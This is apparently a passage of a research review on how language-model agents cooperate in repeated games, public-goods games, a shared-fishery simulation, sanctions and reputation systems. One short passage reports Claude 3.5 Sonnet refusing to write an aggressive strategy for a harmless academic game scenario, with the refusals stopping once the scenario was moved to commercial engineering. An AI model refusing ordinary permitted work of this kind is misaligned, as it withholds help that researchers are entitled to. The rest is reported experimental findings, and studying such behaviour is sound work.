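In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write whole strategies in advance instead of choosing a move each round. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, 25 of each kind for each prompt style. GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into Python programs, which played 1,000-round matches.

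With the standard prompt and no errors in play, GPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with one another at least 99 per cent of the time. Both models' neutral strategies usually opened with cooperation, then played something close to tit-for-tat. The aggressive strategies usually opened with defection. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 26 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the opponent, and did poorly in a separate tournament against 11 human-written strategies.

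A year later, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Cooperative strategies from Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini again cooperated with other cooperative strategies at least 99 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were unusually mild, cooperating 41 per cent of the time even with one another.

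Models clearly give the standard answer to a long game when the brief is cooperative or neutral. Showing that they also stop giving it when it is no longer right requires changing the length of the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this in a series of evolutionary tournaments, reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, strategies with above-average scores gained copies at the expense of the rest, and this repeated for five phases. The prompt included the chance that a match would end after each round, up to 20 earlier moves and an instruction to maximise total score.

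| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini, cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, players can sustain mutual cooperation only if the chance of the game ending after each round is 50 per cent or less. Gemini cooperated when the chance was below that threshold and almost never when it was above. In the last tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase.

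Matches with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round last 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation will have a high cooperation rate in these matches, even if it retaliates later. GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7 per cent shows that it kept opening with cooperation when this was no longer advantageous, but not necessarily that it became more trusting.

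Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation cannot explain results like Gemini's, because the literature contains no record of how to play against other language models under these conditions. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since any textbook on the subject contains the rule that players should defect if the game will probably end immediately. Still, a model that recalls this rule and applies it to the number in the prompt is responding to the incentive.

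In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini gave that chance as a reason to defect for short-term gain, although players could expect three more rounds on average, enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who reciprocates. Each condition ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, added competition between groups. They started from a theory that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation among people than either does alone. In each tournament, six copies of one model chose between actions labelled "action a" and "action b". In one condition, everyone played everyone else individually. In another, the players formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team. The combined condition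 kept the teams but also matched team-mates with each other.

| Model | Repetition only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination raised cooperation in two of the three models, mainly in matches between teammates. Cogito, which did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, cooperated most under group competition alone.

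The incentive is a simpler explanation than the theory about people. In the combined condition, players were told to seek the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two team-mates earn 6 points for the team if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player who cares about the team's total therefore faces no dilemma when matched with a team-mate, because cooperating raises that total whatever the team-mate does.

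In the combined condition, two of a player's five possible opponents were team-mates, while under group competition alone none were. This may also explain why Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more in the first round against unidentified opponents.

### Changing the stopping chance and the payoffs

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested the incentive more directly. They described a situation and asked the model for a choice, rather than running whole matches. They did this 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each outcome of a previous round. They labelled the actions L and R and told the models only that the interaction would last "several rounds".

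GPT-4o's answers matched the grim trigger exactly, and Claude Sonnet 4's matched Forgiver. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were close to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama 3.3 70B's were close to generous tit-for-tat. GPT-5's were between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. These are all familiar strategies, as the recitation explanation would predict, but they are familiar partly because they work well in repeated games.

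Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1 to 50 per cent. Claude played Forgiver at every value, although any chance of ending lets a partner exploit that strategy. A partner who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 5 points and 1, starting with 5. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the defector gains if the game ends after a 5. If the chance of ending is 50 per cent, the defector can expect 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 for a cooperator.

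Llama switched to the grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a chance that the game would end, and used it at all four probabilities Pal and colleagues tested. The grim trigger can sustain cooperation at each of these values, the highest of which is exactly at the threshold, so none of them required a different strategy. Llama seems to have reacted to the wording, but the experiment does not show whether it would have changed strategy again at 75 per cent.

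The other two newer models, Gemini and GPT-5, did adjust as the chance of the game ending rose. Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Both changes are in the direction that theory predicts, although neither model reached an equilibrium strategy.

There was clearer evidence that the models responded to changes in the payoffs. In this test, each player received 10 points if both cooperated and *x* points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 + *x* points and the cooperator received nothing. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own score by *x* points and raised the partner's by 10. Pal and colleagues increased *x* from 0 to 10.

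In a long game, the cost of cooperating, *x*, determines how severe punishment has to be. A defector gains *x* points and loses 10 − *x* in each round of punishment, so a single round deters only if *x* is no more than 5. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift punish for one round and then try to cooperate again, so they are too lenient when *x* is above 5. GPT-4o used win-stay, lose-shift at low costs and the grim trigger at high ones, a change that suits the payoffs. Gemini made a similar switch but also became less likely to cooperate first. GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, while Claude used Forgiver at every cost below 10.

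Pal and colleagues also showed the models two previous rounds instead of one. Theorists have published far less about strategies with this longer memory, so the models had less published work to reproduce. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no partner can profitably exploit in a very long game, but Gemini and Llama did not.

The simplest test is a known last round, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does. When Pal and colleagues announced that a match would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and then defected, in every match. The other four models cooperated to the end.

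Affonso found the same split among newer models in ten-round social dilemmas, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, whereas people in comparable experiments do so in 10 to 20 per cent. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but says they may instead not apply this kind of reasoning to cooperation.

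Even the models that defected in round ten did not extend the same reasoning back to round one. Defecting from the start would have lost them points against partners who were still willing to cooperate, so defecting only in the last round was arguably better.

Overall cooperation rates in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models faced only fixed strategies, with one match for each combination of game and opponent. The models' responses to their opponents' moves are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection, much as tit-for-tat would. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

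### Short horizons and long records

A model may also calculate correctly but for the wrong game. Jung and colleagues found this in their study of unsustainable cooperation, in which five small open models played 30-round matches against two types of fixed opponent. A generous opponent helps sustain mutual cooperation. An extortionate opponent cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but takes more than an equal share of the gains. People tend to resist extortion by withholding cooperation, even when this lowers their own payoff.

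Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones. Yet its written reasoning treated each round in isolation. It calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a one-shot game but ignores how the current choice affects the opponent's next move.

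Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not produce the highest total. Qwen3's gap between the two types of opponent grew to 80 points, and it cooperated much more steadily with generous opponents. The payoffs had not changed, so the model could already take the future into account but did not do so without the reminder.

The two models without explicit reasoning hardly distinguished between the opponents. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which is neither a response to the incentive nor a recognisable strategy, and the reminder did not help.

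In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the incentive constant and varied the number of previous rounds shown in the prompt from 0 to 80. Copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

When the prompt showed no record of earlier rounds, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B to 82 per cent for Mistral 7B. When it showed just the previous round, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. A player would behave this way if it were responding to the incentive, because a threat of retaliation works only if players can see defections, but also if it were reciting tit-for-tat, which depends on the partner's last move.

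Showing models a longer record of past rounds separates the explanations better, because showing 80 rounds instead of 2 changes neither the payoffs nor the chance that the game continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models still cooperated almost every time with the longer record, but cooperation fell from 97 to 85 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 92 to 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Across all four games, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse.

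They traced the decline to the record's content rather than its length. In a two-player trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. With a long record, one stray defection and the retaliation it provoked stay in the prompt for many rounds, and the model keeps reacting to them.

Models often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before choosing. In the game where cooperation was hardest to sustain, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first.

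Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public-goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85 to 100 per cent. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate. Testing the trained model in a game that was likely to end soon would help to distinguish this from forward-looking reasoning.

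### Changing the words but not the payoffs

Disguising the game is another way to test whether models recite known strategies, since a model can recite a strategy only if something in the prompt brings it to mind. Willis and colleagues wrote four scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, one of them about trade negotiations, and avoided the language of game theory. The models still produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies. They may have identified the game from the scenarios, but the procedure also revealed it, because after drafting a general strategy, the model received a description of the actual game and adapted its draft to it.

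The story could still affect whether a model agreed to write a strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive one for a scenario about academics sharing their findings. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the same situation to commercial engineering.

Single sentences had even larger effects in Pal and colleagues' experiments. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, although the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards Forgiver. These models seem able to play several strategies, and the wording helps determine which one they use. A cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about how future payoffs affect a model's choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations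 Without Robustness Audits* (2026) supports this conclusion with four models, whose play changed with the framing of the instructions, the format of the assigned persona and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets out a more systematic test, which runs each game in its standard form, then with a new story and new action names but the same payoffs, and then with payoffs altered so that the remembered answer is no longer right. Each model is also asked separately to name the game. A model is classed as following the payoffs if its choices fit the altered ones, or as following a script if it keeps giving the old answer.

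### A comparison with people

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The models chose between blue and yellow, either with the same partner throughout or with a partner that, according to the prompt, changed between rounds. A self-interested player has much less reason to cooperate when partners change.

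| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed as when they kept the same partner. Gemma's cooperation fell only slightly, Qwen's did not change, and Phi's rose. The other two models, Falcon 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also cooperated far more often than people did when partners changed.

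The models' figures come from single games of 100 rounds, and the prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. That instruction may have discouraged the models from working out how much the future was worth. Even so, Qwen's constant cooperation cannot reflect a judgement about the future, since it cooperated just as much when its partner would not be there to reciprocate.

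## Public-goods games and punishment, 2024 to 2026

Retaliation works between two players because it hurts only the player who defected. In a larger group, a player who stops cooperating in response to one defector also hurts everyone who was still cooperating. Researchers study this problem with public-goods games.

### The arithmetic of a common pool

Suppose *N* players each start with *e* points, a player contributes *c* of them, and a program multiplies the pool by *r* before dividing it equally. The player's payoff is

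*e* − *c* + (*r* / *N*) × (total contributions).

Each contributed point returns *r* / *N* to the contributor and *r* to the group as a whole. If *r* is between 1 and *N*, contributing makes the group richer and the contributor poorer, so the game is a social dilemma.

When three players have one point each and contributions are multiplied by 1.5, each contributed point returns 0.5 to the player who gave it. The table lists one player's payoff.

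| Others who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the point |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

Keeping the point earns half a point more in every row, so contributing nothing is the dominant action. If every player does this, each ends with 1 point instead of 1.5.

Players are more tempted to keep their points when less of each contribution returns to them. In the mildest of Affonso's four-player games, a giver gets back 0.8 of each point contributed, so keeping the point gains a player only 0.2. In the middle version, the giver gets back 0.5, as in the table.

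### One free rider among several contributors

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses groups of three because that is the smallest size at which players can form something like a coalition.

Suppose two players contribute and the third free rides. The contributors get 1 point each per round and the free rider gets 2. If one contributor stops contributing in response, the free rider and the remaining contributor each lose half a point per round, and the retaliator gains half a point. The remaining contributor now sees two players contributing nothing and can't easily tell retaliation from free riding.

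Costly punishment lets players target individual free riders. After each round, players may spend their own points to reduce the points of a player they choose, usually removing three points for each point spent. In the example, spending 0.2 points removes 0.6 from the free rider, more than the 0.5 gained by not contributing. If the free rider then starts to contribute, each of the others gains half a point per round.

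However, a contributor who doesn't pay to punish benefits from the punishment as much as one who does. Each would rather the other paid, and neither has any reason to pay in a round they know is the last. Theorists call this a second-order dilemma, because players can leave punishing to others just as they can leave contributing to others.

### The human pattern and what to measure

People in these experiments typically contribute about half their points in the first round and less in later rounds. In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that players punish others even when they lose points by doing so, and that this punishment restores contributions.

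Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses human data from public-goods games with and without punishment. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every player. Without punishment, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Final-round contributions were 15.2 tokens with punishment and 3.0 without it. A 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that players in some societies also punished those who contributed most.

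To compare a group of models with this pattern, researchers need the contribution in every round and the free-rider share (the proportion of choices that give little or nothing), because groups with the same average contribution can behave very differently. They also need to break punishment down by target, since fining generous players discourages the contributions that punishment is supposed to protect. Where the group depends on a resource that can run out, the basic measure is group survival, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end.

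### Taking from a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of language-model groups, mainly measured the survival of a shared resource. It introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents take from the resource instead of contributing to it. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

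If five agents take 10 tons each per month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If they take 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third.

A public-goods game starts afresh every round, so a group that contributes nothing loses only that round's gains. When agents fish from a shared lake, overfishing also reduces later catches. Contributing nothing is the correct choice for a selfish player in a single round of a public-goods game, but even a selfish agent with the lake to itself would need to leave enough fish to breed. A group that empties the lake may therefore have been greedy or may have failed to plan.

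Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three mathematically equivalent settings, a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 6.7 per cent. The other eight models in the main comparison never did. Several emptied the lake in the first month, which left each agent with a fifth of it, or 20 tons, compared with the 120 tons each would have caught by fishing sustainably.

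Much of this was a failure to plan. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time, and a model's accuracy on that test closely predicted its survival time (*R*² = 0.92). Survival increased by four months on average when each agent's memory included a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present the sentence as a prompt for moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many had trouble working out. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the limit.

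Two other experiments bear more directly on social cohesion. In one, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others. Survival dropped from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. In the other experiment, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk. When they could, they mostly negotiated limits and shared information, and only 1 per cent of their remarks were excuses or threats of consequences.

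Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reused the fishery to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness. They told some agents to maximise their own catch (selfish) and others to maximise the group's total catch (prosocial). The number of prosocial agents ranged from none to all five, and the models included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Changing every agent from selfish to prosocial raised the total gain by about 120 units, extended survival by 4.15 months and cut the share of catches above the sustainable limit by 31 percentage points, averaged over versions with and without contracts.

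Agents told to maximize the group's catch no longer face a dilemma, so some improvement was expected. But the improvement was large, and the models and the lake were the same, which suggests that by 2026 selfish aims explained a good part of the overfishing. Huang and colleagues also warn that one selfish agent can still cause a collapse, and that it gains most relative to the others when no other agent is exploiting the lake.

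### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

GovSim gave agents no way to fine each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation, using a design from a 2006 human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free one. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides among that group's members. Every agent gets another 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the sanctioning group can spend them to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment. If nobody uses sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens per round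 when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

Each agent sees its own last five rounds, including the sanctions it received, and anonymous records of the other agents. The program reshuffles the identity numbers every round, so agents cannot build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent in later rounds. They also cannot talk to each other. The prompt states the rules but does not give the agents a goal.

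The table shows averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high reasoning setting, which ran only once because of their cost. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Free riders | In sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
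| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The top four models do not reason explicitly before they answer, and those in the other rows are all reasoning models. In the human experiment, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the final rounds 93 per cent of them had moved to the sanctioning group.

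Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds. The four non-reasoning models became increasingly cooperative, reaching high contributions and sustaining them. O1-mini increasingly defected, as its agents left the sanctioning group and contributions eventually fell to zero. O3-mini on its low and medium settings did not change, giving about half its tokens whatever happened. O1-preview and o3-mini on the high setting were unstable, switching between contributing and holding back.

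Models with similar average contributions can have different free-rider shares. O1-preview and o3-mini on its low setting both contributed a little over 9 tokens on average, but o1-preview free rode in about half of its choices and contributed 15 tokens or more in 44 per cent. O3-mini almost never did either.

The models differed most strikingly from people in their use of sanctions. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Given its contributions, o3-mini on the high setting would have earned 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. It earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The shortfall of 10.5 tokens corresponds to between two and three punishment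 tokens per agent in every round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups argued for fostering cooperation in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. O1-mini openly justified free riding in 28 per cent of cases, while the cooperative agents hardly ever did. The cooperative agents also said in 85 per cent of cases that they were maximising payoffs. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, so contributing maximises an agent's payoff only if it brings something else, such as rewards from other members. It may well have brought such rewards, since these groups handed out many more rewards than punishments.

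The paper's title attributes the difference to reasoning, and the gap between reasoning models and the others is wide, as it was in Li and Shirado's one-shot games. But the five reasoning entries represent only three models, all from one developer, and they differ from the others in more than their reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning in a public-goods game where scores range from 1 to 1.5, as in the three-player example. Llama 3.3 70B scored the full 1.50 with or without reasoning when it could see at least one earlier round. Reasoning lowered its score, to 1.01, only when it could see none. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.43 when it could see one earlier round and 1.04 when it could see eighty, and reasoning made little difference in either case. Reasoning can therefore undermine cooperation, but in this game its effect depended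 on the model and on what the model could see.

### Punishment with no cooperative gain

Teo's study tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Using a single family removes most of the training differences that complicate comparisons between different companies' models. The rules matched those of the human experiment described above, with four players, ten rounds, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4.

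The title refers to a theory of how far ahead people reason. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Teo argues that each Qwen model settles on a level that depends on the type of game and stays there, without revising its expectations between rounds.

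Averaged over the different settings, the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while people's fell by 0.91. Telling the 32B model "This is the final round" almost never lowered its contribution. But it did respond when told what the other players would contribute on average, raising its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

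Teo then added a punishment stage, in which each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. The last column below shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. It is positive if generous players received more punishment and negative if free riders did.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
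|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Punishment lowered final contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models mainly punished the players who gave most, and only the 32B model clearly targeted those who gave least.

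People who punish generous players are often taking revenge for punishment they received earlier, but the models were not. How much a model punished in one round had almost no relation to how much it had been punished in the round before. In the 1.5B and 14B models, the bias against generous players was strongest in the first round, before any player had been punished. Relabelling the punishments as fees, deductions or points made no consistent difference.

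Punishment of generous players explains part of the result, because it gives players a reason to contribute less. It cannot explain why contributions did not rise in the 32B model's group. If the last column counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, contributing was slightly profitable in that group, since a player who contributed one more token lost 0.6 tokens on the contribution but avoided losing about 0.75 tokens to punishment.

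Teo treats the findings on punishment targets as provisional because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt. The program also recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read a reply, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models that could sanction each other cooperated about as much as people. Teo found that the power to punish did not increase cooperation. These results can be reconciled because only Teo compared the same models with and without punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues always let agents choose between a group with punishment and one without, so the high contributions could reflect a willingness to contribute that the models already had.

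The paper's own checks suggest that the threat of punishment was not keeping contributions high. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens when a punishment removed 1 token instead of 3, and 92 per cent when it cost the punisher 3 tokens instead of 1. It also contributed 94 per cent whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5. Each check was a single run, but weakening the threat should have lowered contributions if they had depended on it. GPT-4o hardly punished anyone and had no free riders. O3-mini on its medium setting spent every round in the sanctioning group and still gave only about half its tokens, so access to sanctions was not enough to produce high contributions. GPT-4o mini did not seem to need that access to contribute highly, and spent two rounds in five outside the sanctioning group.

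Agents in the 2025 study could reward each other and mostly did, whereas Teo's could only punish. This difference could matter, and rerunning the 2025 game with rewards only, with punishments only and with neither would show whether rewards affected the results.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested whether small Qwen models are unusually bad at punishing, using a similar four-player game and twelve open models from several developers. Contributions fell over ten rounds in only one of the eleven models with complete results, and rose in seven. A simple program that contributed in line with what others gave reproduced the decline seen in humans, so the rules of the game did not prevent a decline. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by more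 than half of the endowment.

Those models punished often, spending a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point spent took 3 from the punished agent, so punishment destroyed 10 points per agent in total, while going from no contributions to full contributions would gain each agent only 12. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

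All of these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 classic social experiments. Each model first predicted whether a change in the rules would raise or lower an outcome among people. Copies of the model then played the experiment under both sets of rules. The score is the share of results in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction. On the seven experiments from behavioural economics, the models averaged 0.84 for prediction and 0.30 for play.

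A model can predict how people respond to a change in the rules without responding that way itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model whose beliefs match people's exactly but which always cooperates. Changing the rules can't raise its cooperation, which is already at the maximum. Llama's steady 94 per cent cooperation is close to that case, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly attribute it to the sanctioning group.

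### Leaving punishment to a leader or a law

If individual agents punish badly, a group can leave punishment to a leader. In *When Transparency Backfires*, one member has the sole authority to fine the others, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* lets agents elect managers. Both arrangements depend on how the leader uses this power.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reuses the GovSim lake and lets agents write the rules themselves. Five agents propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and are bound by those that pass. A law can cap catches, fine agents who exceed the cap or expel a member, and the simulation enforces it without using any agent's resources. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and one that runs out of savings drops out for good.

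When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, laws raised that share only from zero to 2.5 per cent.

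Laws whose preview named a member who would be expelled made up 17 per cent of the agents' proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed caps on catches. Rehm then put one expulsion law to repeated votes, varying only when it took effect. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion was set for a future round and the preview named nobody.

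Expulsion in the shrinking lake is not quite punishment, since the member who leaves may have done nothing wrong. It also makes survival figures harder to interpret, because Rehm counts a group as surviving if nobody starved, even if it expelled members. In a version where agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting, all eleven surviving groups ended with fewer than five members. Eleven groups also survived in a version where the agents began with a common reserve of 100 units, but ten of them kept all five members because the agents voted to share the reserve instead of expelling anyone.

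## Reputation and gossip, 2024 to 2026

Players who meet in pairs, unlike contributors to a common pool, can refuse to help a defector and still help everyone else. If partners keep changing, players have to rely on reputation to identify defectors. Reputation experiments give language models a record of how each new partner treated others and measure whether the models act on it.

### How a reputation test works

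Most of these experiments use the donor game, in which only one of the two players makes a decision. A program pairs two agents and makes one the donor. The donor sees some record of the recipient's past and decides whether to help. Helping lowers the donor's score by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. The program adds the decision to the donor's record, and both agents move on to new partners. If no two agents meet twice, reputation is a self-interested donor's only reason to help.

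Agents can learn about one another's past behavior from a raw history, a score or gossip. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), donors saw the percentage of points that earlier donors had given away. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents scored one another and passed on their opinions. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), donors could read comments that earlier recipients had posted.

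Records also differ in how much context they include. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call a reputation first-order if it depends only on what the donor did, as with image scoring, and second-order if it also depends on the recipient's reputation, as with standing.

Experimenters can give the agents a shared rule for judging others' actions or leave the judging to them. They can also assign partners or let agents choose. Letting agents choose makes a bad reputation more damaging, because others can avoid the defector altogether. It also makes the results harder to interpret, since agents may cooperate simply because they have found partners they prefer.

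A high cooperation rate does not prove that reputation works, because some models help strangers even without knowing their history. Experimenters can check by removing the records, but this also removes any hint that others are watching. Shuffling the records, so that each agent appears with another agent's history, keeps that hint and still shows how generous the group is on average, but hides which agents defected. Experimenters can also falsify one agent's record and see whether the others treat that agent differently.

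### The donor game over generations

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play twelve rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor can give away any amount, and the recipient receives double. The agents' goal is to finish with as many units as possible, and they do not know how many rounds they will play. If every donor gave away everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

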